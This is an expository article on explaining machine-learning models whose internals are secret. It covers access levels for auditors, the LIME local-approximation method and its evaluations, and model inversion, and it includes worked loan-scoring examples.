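# Explaining models whose internals are secret: local approximation and model inversion

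## Explaining a model that may not be opened

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a computer sets the weights so that the function's outputs fit a set of examples. The model can then score loan applications, label photographs or write text, but nobody writes down the rules it follows. Explaining one of its decisions means describing, in terms a person can understand, how particular inputs led to a particular result. Many methods begin by examining the model's internals. Some owners do not permit this, because the internals are a trade secret or the weights may hold sensitive data, and the explanation must then be produced without access to them.

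Researchers have proposed two techniques for explaining models whose internals are secret. Local approximation fits a simple model to the hidden model's answers near one input. Inversion reconstructs an input from the numbers that the model computes or returns. The techniques are useful for different questions and require different degrees of access, which determines who can use them.

### Why owners keep models closed

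The most familiar reason for keeping a model closed is commercial secrecy. In *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020) list the violation of trade secrets among seven costs of explaining algorithms, and add that too much transparency could hurt small competitors more than large ones. They doubt that forced disclosure would achieve much in ordinary cases, since source code usually contributes little to an explanation, but accept that the authorities will still want it after a serious accident.

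Large AI developers have recently become less transparent. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies scores out of 100 for what they tell the public. The average was 40, down from 58 in 2024. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, which revised its indicators and added new companies in 2025, but most companies scored in both years also went down. The index covers much more than weights, and DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged only 30 even though all three had released flagship models openly.

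Security is another reason to keep a model secret. Beaudouin and colleagues point out that a bank that publishes how its model detects money laundering teaches launderers how to avoid detection, and a search engine that publishes its ranking method lets web publishers raise their own pages in the results. Explaining a single decision carries a similar risk, since an explanation good enough to help an honest customer may also help a launderer.

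An owner who publishes a model's weights may also be publishing personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the European Union's data protection authorities, addressed this problem in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The opinion holds that information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if the designers never meant the model to give it out. Under the opinion, a model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of obtaining a person's data from it, whether by direct extraction or through queries, is insignificant. National authorities have to judge this case by case, and they may reach different answers for a public model and for one that only employees can use.

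These reasons call for different degrees of secrecy. A non-disclosure agreement can protect a trade secret while an inspector reads the weights, but it gives less protection to the people whose data the weights contain, because they are not party to it.

### Levels of access, and who has them

| Level | What a person with this access obtains | Usual holder, for a closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | The final answer, such as "refuse" | Any user |
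| Class probabilities | A number for each possible answer, such as 0.83 for "refuse" | Users of interfaces that return them |
| Gradients | The rate at which the output changes as each number in the input changes | The owner, and inspectors with a special interface |
| Full weights | All of the above, the model's internal activations, and the means to copy it | The owner |

Black-box access is the ability only to send inputs to a model and see its outputs, whether those are bare labels or probabilities. White-box access is access to the weights, the internal activations (the numbers the model computes between input and output) and the gradients. Papers differ on how to classify access to probabilities. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) puts it in a middle category, grey-box access, while *PPO-MI* (2025), a paper on inversion attacks,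 counts it as black-box. Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box" access, which lets an inspector run any computation on the model through an interface but not copy its parameters. That arrangement separates the last two rows of the table.

Each higher level of access reveals more about the model. An evaluator who receives log-probabilities (the logarithms of the model's probabilities) may be able to work out the model's size and parts of its architecture, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

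For both techniques, the most important difference in access is between seeing probabilities and seeing gradients. The simplest way for an outsider to estimate a gradient is to slightly change one input number at a time and record how much the probability changes. A colour image of 200 by 200 pixels contains 120,000 numbers, so one estimate takes 120,001 queries, and a search that follows gradients may need a new estimate at each of several hundred steps. The owner gets the exact gradient from a single backward pass through the network. If the model returns only labels, most small changes to the input have no effect that the outsider can see.

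An explanation may thus come from the model's owner or from an outsider. The owner has white-box access and can use any method, but has a stake in how the explanation turns out. The outsider may be a customer, a journalist, a regulator or an auditor, and usually has black-box access. Charnock and colleagues find that AI companies often give even invited evaluators only black-box access, and only for short periods. The evaluation group Apollo Research and the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observes that developers still largely decide how much an outsider sees.

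*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum that every auditor should have, partly because queries show how the actual system behaves. Casper and colleagues think a rigorous audit needs more. The two positions are compatible, but theirs is stronger when the question concerns the model's reasoning or its behaviour on inputs that nobody has thought to try.

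### Explanation without transparency

The best-known case for explaining a model while leaving it closed comes from a group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, began with what American law demands of human decision-makers. The law varies a good deal in when it requires an explanation, but they found it fairly consistent in what an explanation must contain. It should answer at least one of these questions:

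- Which factors weighed most heavily in the result?
- Would the result have been different if one particular factor had been different?
- Why did the decision-maker treat two apparently similar cases differently, or two dissimilar cases alike?

Explanation differs from transparency in that it does not require a description of a system's internal workings. A court that asks a lender for reasons does not ask which signals passed through the lender's neurons, and on the same view it does not need to know "the flow of bits" through an AI system.

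The questions do require knowledge of how the output responds to the input, which queries can supply. If the dispute is whether race played an improper part in a loan decision, an examiner can resubmit the application with only the race changed. A different outcome is evidence that race mattered. Doshi-Velez and colleagues think this is enough for the law, and the company can work out in private whether bad data or a bad algorithm was to blame.

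They go on to propose that regulators treat the explanation system as a separate thing from the AI system. The hidden model takes an input and produces a prediction. The explanation system produces a rule that a person can read, and the rule takes the same input and makes its own prediction of what the hidden model will return. The rule is locally faithful if the two predictions stay the same under small changes to the input. Anyone who can query both can check this, and the natural measure is the share of changed inputs on which they agree. With f for the hidden model, g for the rule, and N changed copies of the input:

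fidelity = (number of copies z for which g(z) = f(z)) / N

Suppose a bank's model refuses an applicant who earns £28,000, and the bank explains that "the model refuses anyone who earns less than £30,000". An examiner makes 200 small variations on the application and finds that the rule and the model agree on 184. The rule's fidelity is therefore 92 per cent, and the 16 disagreements show where it fails. Doshi-Velez and colleagues suggested using this approach in regulation, where a law could require a system to be explainable in a stated proportion of cases, or in certain contexts, instead of always.

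*A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) defines fidelity as the extent to which a simple model imitates the black box. Unlike accuracy, which compares predictions with the real world, fidelity compares them with the black box's answers. A faithful rule for a bad model should therefore reproduce the model's mistakes.

If the bank's model had refused 180 of the 200 variants, a rule that refuses everybody would score 90 per cent without identifying any factor, and the 92 per cent above would be only two points better. The result also depends on which changes the examiner makes and how large they are.

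A deeper objection is that an explanation can match a model's outputs without matching its reasons. Beaudouin and colleagues call such explanations "an educated guess" about what happens inside the black box, with no guarantee of being right. Casper and colleagues add that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still have biases in its underlying reasoning. The objection matters little for the question "would a different income have changed this decision?", because querying the model with a different income answers it. It matters much more for a list of main factors, because two different lists can predict the same outputs when the factors are correlated.

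Doshi-Velez and colleagues concede a related weakness. AI systems can easily reconstruct a sensitive trait from other data, such as age or gender from shopping records, so removing the trait from the inputs does not remove its influence. They propose collecting the trait to test for its proxies, which means gathering more personal data. They also want designers to fix the terms of explanation in advance and store the data from each decision. On their account, an owner can keep a model secret only with this preparation, and checking the storage may itself take some transparency.

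### What the argument takes for granted

The separate explanation system works only if the answers are honest and come from the model that made the decision. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the outputs on the test cases without fixing the flaw. An owner whom European law requires to explain a decision has a motive to do so. One attempted safeguard is ExpProof, a cryptographic proof that an explanation came from the model to which its owner had committed. Answers can also be misleading without any intent to deceive. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists providers that substitute weaker models under heavy load without telling the evaluators.

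An examiner also needs enough queries. An input with ten parts that the examiner can switch on or off has 1,024 variants. With thirty parts there are more than a billion, so any real test covers only a small sample of them. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports "crushingly low rate limits" on some interfaces, and mid-evaluation updates that invalidate earlier results. An owner who runs the explanation system in-house has neither problem.

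Finally, a suitable simple model has to exist. People generally accept only a few forms as readable, and Guidotti and colleagues name decision trees, rules and linear models. If the hidden model's behaviour changes sharply and irregularly even among close neighbours of the input, none of these may fit, however many honest answers are collected.

### Two questions about an input

Local approximation follows the Doshi-Velez and Kortz programme almost exactly. It identifies which parts of a particular input moved the output. The method divides the input into interpretable components, which are parts a person can recognise and switch on or off, such as words or patches of an image. It sends the model perturbed samples, which are copies with some components removed or changed, and fits a local surrogate, a simple model that imitates the hidden one near that input. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro,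 Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the standard version, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). In the paper's example, a model predicts flu, and the explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The surrogate's local fidelity is how closely its outputs match the model's near the input. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is a complete description of the model. The method needs only black-box access, so both outsiders and the owner can use it.

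Inversion shows what information about the input survives inside a model. Each layer, or stage of computation, in a neural network turns the input into a list of numbers called a representation. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, start from the representation of a known photograph and search for images that produce nearly the same one. They distinguish this from work on how a network obtains its outputs. Several images usually fit. Their opening example shows five reconstructions from one list of 1,000 numbers, all practically equivalent to the network. Details that vary freely among such images are missing from the representation, and in a network that passes information only forwards, later layers cannot use them. A detail that survives may still not affect the decision, so inversion cannot show why a bank refused an applicant,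 though it can help an engineer rule out some reasons. The search needs gradients, the derivatives of the representation, so the owner of a secret model can run it but an outsider with black-box access cannot.

Security researchers use the word inversion differently, for attacks that aim to recover private data about people. In *Model Inversion Attacks* (2024), Zhou, Zhu and colleagues define such an attack as using access to a trained model to reconstruct training examples or to infer sensitive characteristics that the model represents. Unlike Mahendran and Vedaldi, who already have the photograph and want to learn about the network, an attacker uses some access to the network to try to recover the photograph or something close to it. Recent attacks generally aim to produce an image representative of a whole class, according to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data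 privacy* (2026). In a face-recognition system, where each class is one person, that image is a likeness of the person.

The access requirements differ too. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes some attacks that use gradients and activations, and others that use only output scores or labels. According to *Robust Privacy* (2026), Fredrikson and colleagues showed that recognisable faces could be recovered with black-box access to a model's confidence values, which are its output probabilities, and Kahla and colleagues developed an attack that needs only labels. *PPO-MI* notes that black-box attacks often need more queries and succeed less often than white-box ones. Some have beaten older white-box attacks on low-resolution images, but the newest high-resolution white-box attacks should do better, according to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data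 privacy*. Withholding gradients therefore prevents outsiders from using Mahendran and Vedaldi's method, but attackers can still proceed with some loss of efficiency.

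## LIME, the local approximation method of 2016

LIME explains a decision with a short list of the input's parts, each with a number for how much it raised or lowered the model's answer. Ribeiro and colleagues designed the method to need only black-box access so that it would work for any classifier, including types not yet invented. In *Which LIME should I trust?*, a survey of the method's variants, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) count more than 21,000 papers that had cited LIME by January 2025.

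### Components, samples and queries

The person running LIME first chooses the interpretable components, usually the distinct words of a text or the superpixels of a photograph (connected patches of similar pixels). These components can differ from the features the model uses. A text classifier may turn each word into a long list of numbers that means nothing to a reader, but the explanation can still consist of words. A row of ones and zeros, written z′, records which components are present, so the original input is represented by all ones.

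The algorithm then makes perturbed samples by switching components off at random. For each sample it first picks how many components to keep, with every number equally likely, and then picks which ones. This produces more near-complete copies than a coin toss for each component would. A text with ten distinct words has 252 variants that keep five words and only ten that keep nine, but the algorithm draws about the same number of samples from each group.

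The hidden model cannot take a row of ones and zeros as input, so the algorithm converts each row back into an ordinary input, z. It deletes the missing words from text and paints the missing patches of an image grey. Tabular data is harder to handle because a loan applicant's income cannot be left blank. Knab and colleagues describe two common substitutes, a value drawn at random from a suitable distribution and a fixed reference value. The choice affects what the result means, because a weight for "high income" measures the effect of this applicant's income compared with the income that replaced it.

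Next, the model scores every sample. The score f(z) is normally the probability of one class, so a model with several classes needs a separate explanation for each. Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on a picture that Google's Inception network scored as 0.32 electric guitar, 0.24 acoustic guitar and 0.21 Labrador. The guitar was acoustic, and the patches that LIME selected for "electric guitar" suggested that the fretboard caused the mistake.

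These queries take up most of the algorithm's running time. With 5,000 samples, explaining one prediction of a random forest (a classifier that combines decision trees, here 1,000 of them) took less than three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one of the Inception network's predictions took about ten minutes. The owner of a secret model pays only for computing time, but an outsider may have to pay for each query and may reach a rate limit long before the 5,000th.

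Someone with white-box access could calculate gradients instead, but they would not be a full substitute. When a model is very confident, tiny changes to the input hardly affect its output, so the gradient is close to zero and, as Ribeiro and colleagues point out, hard to interpret. Deleting a whole word is a much larger change and may still change the score.

### Fitting the surrogate

A review with one word missing is still nearly the same review, while a review with forty words missing may have little in common with it. LIME therefore gives each sample a weight that falls as its distance from the original grows. This rule is the proximity kernel:

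π(z) = exp(−D² / σ²)

D is the distance and σ is the kernel's width, which determines how quickly the weight falls. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest cosine distance (based on the angle between two lists of numbers) for text and straight-line distance for images. In the version that Knab and colleagues describe, D is the straight-line distance between the two rows of ones and zeros, so D² is the number of components removed. The user has to choose the width. The documentation of eli5, a Python library with its own implementation of LIME, warns that a different neighbourhood size can produce an opposite explanation.

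The local surrogate, g, is a linear model. It gives each component a weight and adds up the weights of those that are present. The algorithm looks for the weights that make this total disagree least with the hidden model, with disagreement defined as the weighted squared loss:

L = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

For each sample, the calculation squares the gap between the model's score and the surrogate's, then multiplies the square by the kernel weight. It then sums the results over all samples. Squaring makes one large error add more to the sum than several small ones of the same total size, and the kernel makes an error near the original input add more than an equal error far away.

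A surrogate with a weight for each of 300 words would be as hard to read as the model it describes. The full objective therefore adds a complexity penalty, Ω(g), to the loss, and the explanation is the surrogate with the lowest sum. In the 2016 version, Ω(g) is zero if at most K components have non-zero weights and infinite otherwise, so K is a hard limit. No single value of K suits every reader. *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) mentions one case in which users found 41 rules overwhelming and another in which someone patiently worked through 29,050.

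The limit makes an exact solution impractical. A text with 100 distinct words contains about 17 trillion different sets of ten, and an exhaustive search would have to fit a surrogate to each. LIME takes a shortcut in two stages, which its designers call K-Lasso:

1. The algorithm runs the Lasso, a form of regression that adds a charge proportional to the absolute size of the weights. A high charge pushes every weight to zero. As the charge falls, components begin to receive non-zero weights, and the algorithm takes K of them from this sequence.
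2. It discards the Lasso's weights, which the charge has made too small, and fits the K chosen components again by least squares, this time minimising only the weighted squared loss.

Software named LIME may use a different method from the 2016 paper. The Python library lime uses ridge regression by default for the final fit, according to its documentation. Like the Lasso, ridge regression penalizes large weights, but it usually shrinks them without removing any. The R package lime offers the Lasso as one of several options. By default, it adds features one at a time for explanations of up to six features, and keeps the features with the largest ridge weights for longer explanations.

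Two people can thus run LIME on the same decision and get different lists. Even with identical settings, a new set of random samples may change the result, and Knab and colleagues list this instability among five recurring problems with LIME. These differences matter particularly when the owner of a secret model produces the explanation, because the owner chooses the components, the replacement values, the width and K, and could run the algorithm several times and publish the most convenient result. An outsider can check the explanation only if the owner discloses the settings and allows enough queries to repeat the procedure.

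### A loan decision worked through

Suppose a bank's model gives a score of 0.9 to an applicant with a high income and no arrears (overdue debts). An examiner treats these two facts as components a and b. Two components have only four combinations, so the examiner can query them all without random sampling. D² is the number of components removed, and σ² is 1.

| High income (a) | No arrears (b) | Removed (D²) | Kernel weight | Model's score | Surrogate's score |
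|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

The surrogate is g = c + w(a) × a + w(b) × b, where the constant c is the score when both components are absent. Ribeiro and colleagues' published formula has no constant, but implementations commonly add one. Leaving it out here would change the weights only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.54.

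The examiner can find the weights by hand. Losing the high income lowers the model's score by 0.4 if the applicant has no arrears, and by 0.1 if there are arrears. The fitted weight for income is an average of these two effects, in which the second counts for only 0.368 (e⁻¹) as much as the first because it occurs further from the original application. The same calculation for arrears uses effects of 0.6 and 0.3:

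w(a) = (1 × 0.4 + 0.368 × 0.1) / 1.368 ≈ 0.32

w(b) = (1 × 0.6 + 0.368 × 0.3) / 1.368 ≈ 0.52

This shortcut depends on having all four combinations and on the kernel weight for two removals being the square of the weight for one. The constant is about 0.04. For the actual applicant, the surrogate gives 0.04 + 0.32 + 0.52 = 0.88, compared with the model's 0.9.

The explanation puts the factors in the right order, since arrears would have hurt this applicant more than a low income, but its weights are harder to use. The income weight of 0.32 does not match the real effect of a high income, which is 0.4 for an applicant without arrears and 0.1 for one with them. A sum of separate weights cannot express that difference. If the applicant asks what would have happened with a lower income, the examiner should give the model's output, 0.5, rather than the surrogate's 0.56. The weights are more useful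 when an input has so many components that nobody could read the individual outputs.

The surrogate accounts for about 95 per cent of the weighted variation in the model's scores, by the usual statistical measure. But it gives an applicant with neither advantage a score of 0.04, where the model gives 0.2. This large error barely affects the measure because the kernel gives that case so little weight.

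Setting K to 1 would leave only the clean record in the explanation. Its weight would stay at 0.52, but the surrogate's score for the applicant would drop from 0.88 to 0.79. A shorter list is easier to read but matches the model less closely.

LIME can also run on bare labels, with 1 for "accept" and 0 for "refuse", but its explanation may then lose detail. If the bank accepted only scores above 0.6 and returned just the decision, the examiner would see one acceptance and three refusals. Both components would then receive a weight of 0.73, and the examiner could no longer tell that arrears mattered more than income.

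### Choosing explanations to represent the whole model

A person deciding whether to rely on a model needs to see how it treated more than one input, but doesn't have time to read thousands of explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore added submodular pick, a procedure that selects a small number of explanations, B, to show that person. LIME with submodular pick is called SP-LIME.

The procedure begins by running LIME on every input in a collection, and puts the results in a table with a row for each input and a column for each component. The entries W are the absolute values of the weights. For text, the importance of component j in the whole collection is the square root of its column's total:

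I(j) = √(Σ W(i, j)), summed over all inputs i

The coverage of a set of explanations is the total importance of the components that appear in at least one of them. Each component counts once, however many explanations contain it, so adding a second explanation that lists the same words as the first does not increase coverage.

Suppose LIME has explained three messages, and every word in an explanation has a weight of 1. The first two explanations both list "God" and "Bible", while the third lists only "Posting". "God" and "Bible" each have an importance of √2, or about 1.41, and "Posting" has an importance of 1. If the reader will look at two explanations, the procedure starts with the first message, whose words have a total importance of 2.83. It then picks the third, which adds 1, because the second would add nothing. The reader therefore sees "Posting", which a random selection might well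 have missed.

Finding the best set of explanations is computationally hard when the collection is large, so submodular pick builds a set step by step, each time adding the explanation that increases coverage most. Coverage is submodular, meaning that it has diminishing returns. An explanation never adds more coverage to a set than it would add to a smaller part of that set. For submodular functions of this kind, the step-by-step method is proven to reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best achievable coverage.

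The guarantee concerns how many important components the reader sees, not how well the reader then understands the model. Using absolute values also hides disagreement between explanations, since a word that counts for a class in one message and against it in another still gets a high importance. In their companion paper, Ribeiro and colleagues warn that a flexible model may use the same feature differently depending on the other features, so that local explanations conflict. They also found it unclear how to apply the procedure to images, where a patch in one picture has no counterpart in the next, or to tables, where nearly every column has a value in every row.

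Submodular pick needs only black-box access, but it requires many queries. Explaining 400 inputs with 5,000 samples each takes two million. It also requires a collection of realistic inputs. A bank has its past applications on file, but a journalist investigating the bank would have to collect or invent some.

### Tests on known models and simulated users

No one can check an explanation of an opaque model against the right answer, so Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME's faithfulness on models that people can read. They trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees to tell positive product reviews from negative ones, using two collections of 2,000 reviews each, one of books and one of DVDs. They restricted the classifiers to at most ten words for any one review, so they knew which words each prediction had used. LIME drew 15,000 samples for each explanation and could name ten words.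 On average, it recovered more than 90 per cent of the words a prediction had used, for both types of classifier and both collections.

A rival method, which removed the most influential words one by one until the prediction changed, did much worse than LIME on decision trees, because removing a single word often has no effect on a tree's prediction. LIME removes many words together, so it can detect a word whose influence appears only when others are missing.

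The 90 per cent figure is recall, the share of the words a classifier actually used that appear in LIME's explanation. It does not measure whether LIME gave those words the right weights, and irrelevant words in the explanation do not lower it. If a classifier used only six words, an explanation that listed all six and four irrelevant ones would still score 100 per cent. Because explanations and classifiers were both limited to ten words, an explanation always had room for every word the classifier used.

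Unlike the first test, the second used the weights. The researchers labelled a random quarter of the words untrustworthy, as if a user had recognised them as errors in the data. A prediction counted as trustworthy if it stayed the same when those words were removed. A simulated user then judged each prediction from the explanation alone, by subtracting the weights of the untrustworthy words and checking whether the surrogate's prediction changed. The score was F1, which combines the share of trusted predictions that were trustworthy with the share of trustworthy predictions that were trusted. The table gives the range of scores across four types of classifier, including a random forest that people could not have interpreted directly.

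| Source of the explanation | F1, books | F1, DVDs |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 94.5–96.7 | 91.8–96.6 |
| Parzen (gradient of a smooth imitation of the whole model) | 84.0–94.3 | 81.7–94.2 |
| Removing words one by one | 45.0–53.7 | 46.6–58.1 |
| Random words | 14.6–14.8 | 14.2–14.5 |

The informative comparison is with Parzen, over which LIME's lead ranges from about two points on the random forests to more than twelve elsewhere. The bottom two methods provide no weights, so the simulated user rejected a prediction whenever its explanation contained an untrustworthy word. Ten random words have only about a 6 per cent chance of containing none, so random selection was almost certain to score low. The task was also easier than estimating the weights accurately, because a surrogate with inaccurate weights may still change its prediction in the same cases as the model.

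A third simulation tested whether explanations help a user choose between two models. The researchers added ten artificial words that were linked to one class in the training and validation data but carried no information in the test data. They trained pairs of random forests until they had two whose validation accuracy differed by no more than 0.1 percentage points and whose test accuracy differed by at least 5. Validation accuracy, the usual measure of quality, therefore could not show which forest was better. The simulated user distrusted any artificial word that appeared in an explanation. Averaged over 800 runs, this user chose the better forest most reliably with SP-LIME. The advantage over randomly chosen explanations was greatest when the user saw only a few explanations.

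### Tests with people

For their experiments with people, Ribeiro and colleagues used messages from two online discussion groups, one about Christianity and one about atheism. A classifier trained to tell them apart correctly classified 94.0 per cent of the test messages. According to LIME, the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the training messages, 99 per cent of them from the atheism group.

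The researchers trained a second classifier after removing many of these accidental clues by hand. It scored 88.6 per cent on the original test messages, lower than the first. They then tested both classifiers on 819 new web pages for each class. The first, despite its higher score on the original test, fell to 57.3 per cent, not far above guessing, while the second reached 69.0 per cent.

Crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then judged which classifier would do better in the real world. They knew something about religion but were not specialists in machine learning. Each worker saw six messages, with the two classifiers' explanations of up to six words shown side by side. Each combination of explanation method and selection method had 100 workers. With LIME and submodular pick, 89 per cent chose correctly. Workers did noticeably worse with randomly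 selected messages, and LIME beat the method of removing words one by one under both selection methods.

These comparisons show which explanations helped more, but no group chose from the messages and predictions alone, so the benefit of having any explanation is uncertain. Ribeiro and colleagues do cite an earlier study whose participants failed to notice the faults in the same data even after examining many of the classifier's mistakes. The task also suited the method, because anyone can see that "Posting" is not a religious word. Someone reading a credit model's explanation may not know whether, for example, time at an address is a sensible thing to use.

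In a related experiment, workers improved the worse classifier by marking words that it should ignore. Ten people each saw ten explanations, and the researchers retrained the classifier separately on each person's choices. Five new people then repeated the task on each of the ten retrained classifiers, and five more on each of the resulting fifty, which produced 250 classifiers in the third round. Average accuracy on the web pages rose, although the workers had never seen the pages and the three rounds took only about eleven minutes in total. With submodular pick, each sequence removed an average of 200 words, and at least half of the workers agreed on 174 of them. An outsider could make the same list of suspicious words, but retraining the classifier requires control of it.

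The best-known experiment used photographs of wolves and huskies. The researchers trained a classifier on 20 pictures, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. The researchers then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct, and the two errors were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, both before and after seeing LIME's explanations for the same pictures.

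| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the bad classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Three independent readers judged by majority vote whether each answer mentioned the snow. The rise from 12 to 25 is large and is consistent with the explanations having displayed patches of snow. But the study had no control group. Every student saw the same ten pictures and answered the same questions twice, so some might have noticed the snow on a second look without any help. Being asked again whether they trusted the classifier may also have suggested to students that something was wrong with it.

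The classifier was also built to be bad, and the students had no good one to compare it with. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the explanations helped the students recognise a bad model or whether seeing any explanation would have lowered their confidence in any model. The fault was also unusually easy to show, because snow occupies patches of the picture that LIME can hide.

### What a short linear explanation cannot express

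Some faults don't correspond to any particular patch or word. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies sepia-toned photographs as "retro". The tint covers the whole picture, so greying out one patch leaves it in all the others. No list of patches can explain the decision, however many queries the examiner makes. An examiner who suspected the tint could make colour a component, but would have to choose which components to try without help from LIME. The model's owner can guess better than an outsider because the owner knows how the model was designed and what data went into it.

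The other limit LIME's designers acknowledge is that a model may be strongly non-linear close to the input. Suppose a lender scores applicants 0.9 if they have a guarantor or own a home, and 0.1 if they have neither. An applicant with both could lose either one without lowering their score. With the settings from the earlier loan example, LIME gives each a weight of about 0.22, which wrongly suggests that losing one would lower the score. The companion paper has a similar example from language. The sentence "This is not bad." is positive only because "not" and "bad" are combined, and for one neural network Ribeiro and colleagues obtained a positive weight for both words. A reader who took the weight for "bad" literally would expect the network to treat the word as praise in other sentences.

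"Why Should I Trust You?" proposes measuring the surrogate's local fidelity on the perturbed samples and showing the result to the user. This requires no extra queries, because the algorithm already has the model's outputs for those samples. Low fidelity would be a reason to disregard the explanation or try another type of surrogate, such as a decision tree. The measurement depends on the choice of samples and kernel, so a high score is less conclusive.

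Later that year, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) also pointed out, in *Nothing Else Matters*, that even a faithful linear explanation does not show how far from the original input it remains valid. A second applicant who sees the weights 0.32 and 0.52 cannot tell whether they apply to her. The paper proposes a different kind of surrogate, an if-then rule called an anchor. In one example, from a model that predicts salaries, the rule is that if a person has no education beyond high school, the model will almost always predict $50,000 or less, whatever the other entries are. The algorithm looks for the shortest rule whose precision reaches a chosen level, such as 95 per cent. Precision is the share of cases meeting the rule's conditions in which the model gives the same answer as for the original input.

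An anchor is close to the readable rule that Doshi-Velez and colleagues wanted from a separate explanation system. On salary data and hospital readmission data, anchors predicted the model's answers more accurately than linear explanations did when both covered the same share of cases. LIME does not specify the region where a linear explanation applies, however, so for this comparison the researchers used everything within a certain distance of the original input. They acknowledge that the data favoured rules, because both models behaved simply over most of the possible inputs. Ribeiro's doctoral thesis, *Model-Agnostic Explanations and Evaluation of Machine Learning* (2018), adds a study in which users predicted models' behaviour from anchors with consistently high precision, and faster than with the alternatives.

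Anchors, like all explanations of this type, are still approximations. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that some fields may need exact explanations for legal or ethical reasons, and that using a black box there may be unacceptable or even illegal. They see a stronger argument in those cases for a model that people can read directly. An owner could not supply such a model while keeping its workings secret.

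## How closely LIME's answers match functions that are known

The 2016 tests showed that LIME usually finds the words a readable classifier relies on. They gave much weaker evidence that it assigns those words the right weights. Researchers can check the weights by running LIME on functions simple enough that they can calculate the right weights beforehand. An outsider studying a secret model has to rely on such tests.

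### What the software computes for tables of numbers

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, analysed the default version of the Python software for tabular data. This version divides each feature into p bins, four by default, with boundaries that put equal shares of the training data in each. For an applicant who earns £45,000, the interpretable component might be "income is in the third bin". To make a perturbed sample, the software picks a bin at random for every feature and then draws a value inside it from a truncated bell curve. The kernel weight depends only on k, the number of features whose bin has changed:

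π = exp(−k / 2ν²)

Here ν is the kernel's width, and 2ν² takes the place of σ² in the earlier loan example.

As the number of samples grows, the surrogate's weights settle at fixed values. For feature j, the value is:

β(j) = [p²c² × E(π z(j) f) − pc × E(π f)] / [(pc − 1) × c^d], where c = 1/p + (1 − 1/p) × exp(−1 / 2ν²)

E is the average over all the samples the software could draw, f is the hidden model's output, z(j) is 1 if feature j stayed in its original bin and 0 if it moved, and d is the number of features. The formula applies when all features are continuous, the model's output is bounded, and the input lies inside the range of the bins. It also requires a plain least-squares fit, with no complexity penalty and no limit on the number of features.

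The formula is easier to interpret when the kernel is so wide that every sample counts equally:

β(j) = p/(p − 1) × (average output when feature j stays in its bin − average output overall)

In the loan example with two bins, the average score is 0.475 and the average score with a high income is 0.6, so the weight for income is 2 × (0.6 − 0.475) = 0.25. This weight measures the difference in average score between the applicant's income bin and the other bin while the other features vary, so it differs from the effect of a small raise.

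Garreau and von Luxburg prove that, for any bounded model, LIME gives a feature the model never uses a weight of zero, apart from sampling noise. A clearly non-zero weight for race is therefore good evidence that the model responds to race on LIME's samples. They also prove that two applicants whose features all fall in the same bins get the same explanation, even if the model scores them differently.

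The model's owner can compute the bins from the training data. An outsider has to get a similar dataset or guess the bin boundaries, and LIME's answer depends on those boundaries.

### Linear functions

If the model is linear, so that its output is a sum of terms λ(j) × x(j), the formula reduces to:

β(j) = λ(j) × [1/(p − 1)] × Σ (m(own bin) − m(b)), summed over all bins b

The symbol m(b) is the average value that the software draws in bin b. The weight is proportional to λ(j), the function's gradient for that feature, and the kernel width has no effect. This is the main reassuring result, but the factor that multiplies λ(j) can be negative or zero.

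Suppose that incomes are spread evenly from £0 to £80,000 and a model adds 0.01 to the score for every £1,000. With four bins, the average incomes in the bins are £10,000, £30,000, £50,000 and £70,000. An applicant who earns £45,000 falls in the third bin, and LIME gives income a weight of 0.01 × (40 + 20 − 20)/3, or about 0.13. With five bins, the same applicant falls in the middle bin, where the differences between its average and the other bins' averages cancel, so the weight is zero. Garreau and von Luxburg brought every LIME weight close to zero for a ten-feature linear model by changing from four bins to five.

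The weights can also change sharply at a bin boundary. With four bins, someone on £41,000 gets +0.13 for income and someone on £39,000 gets −0.13, although the model's scores for them differ by only 0.02. Both weights are correct as comparisons with the other bins, but a reader who took them as the effect of earning slightly more would badly misread one of them.

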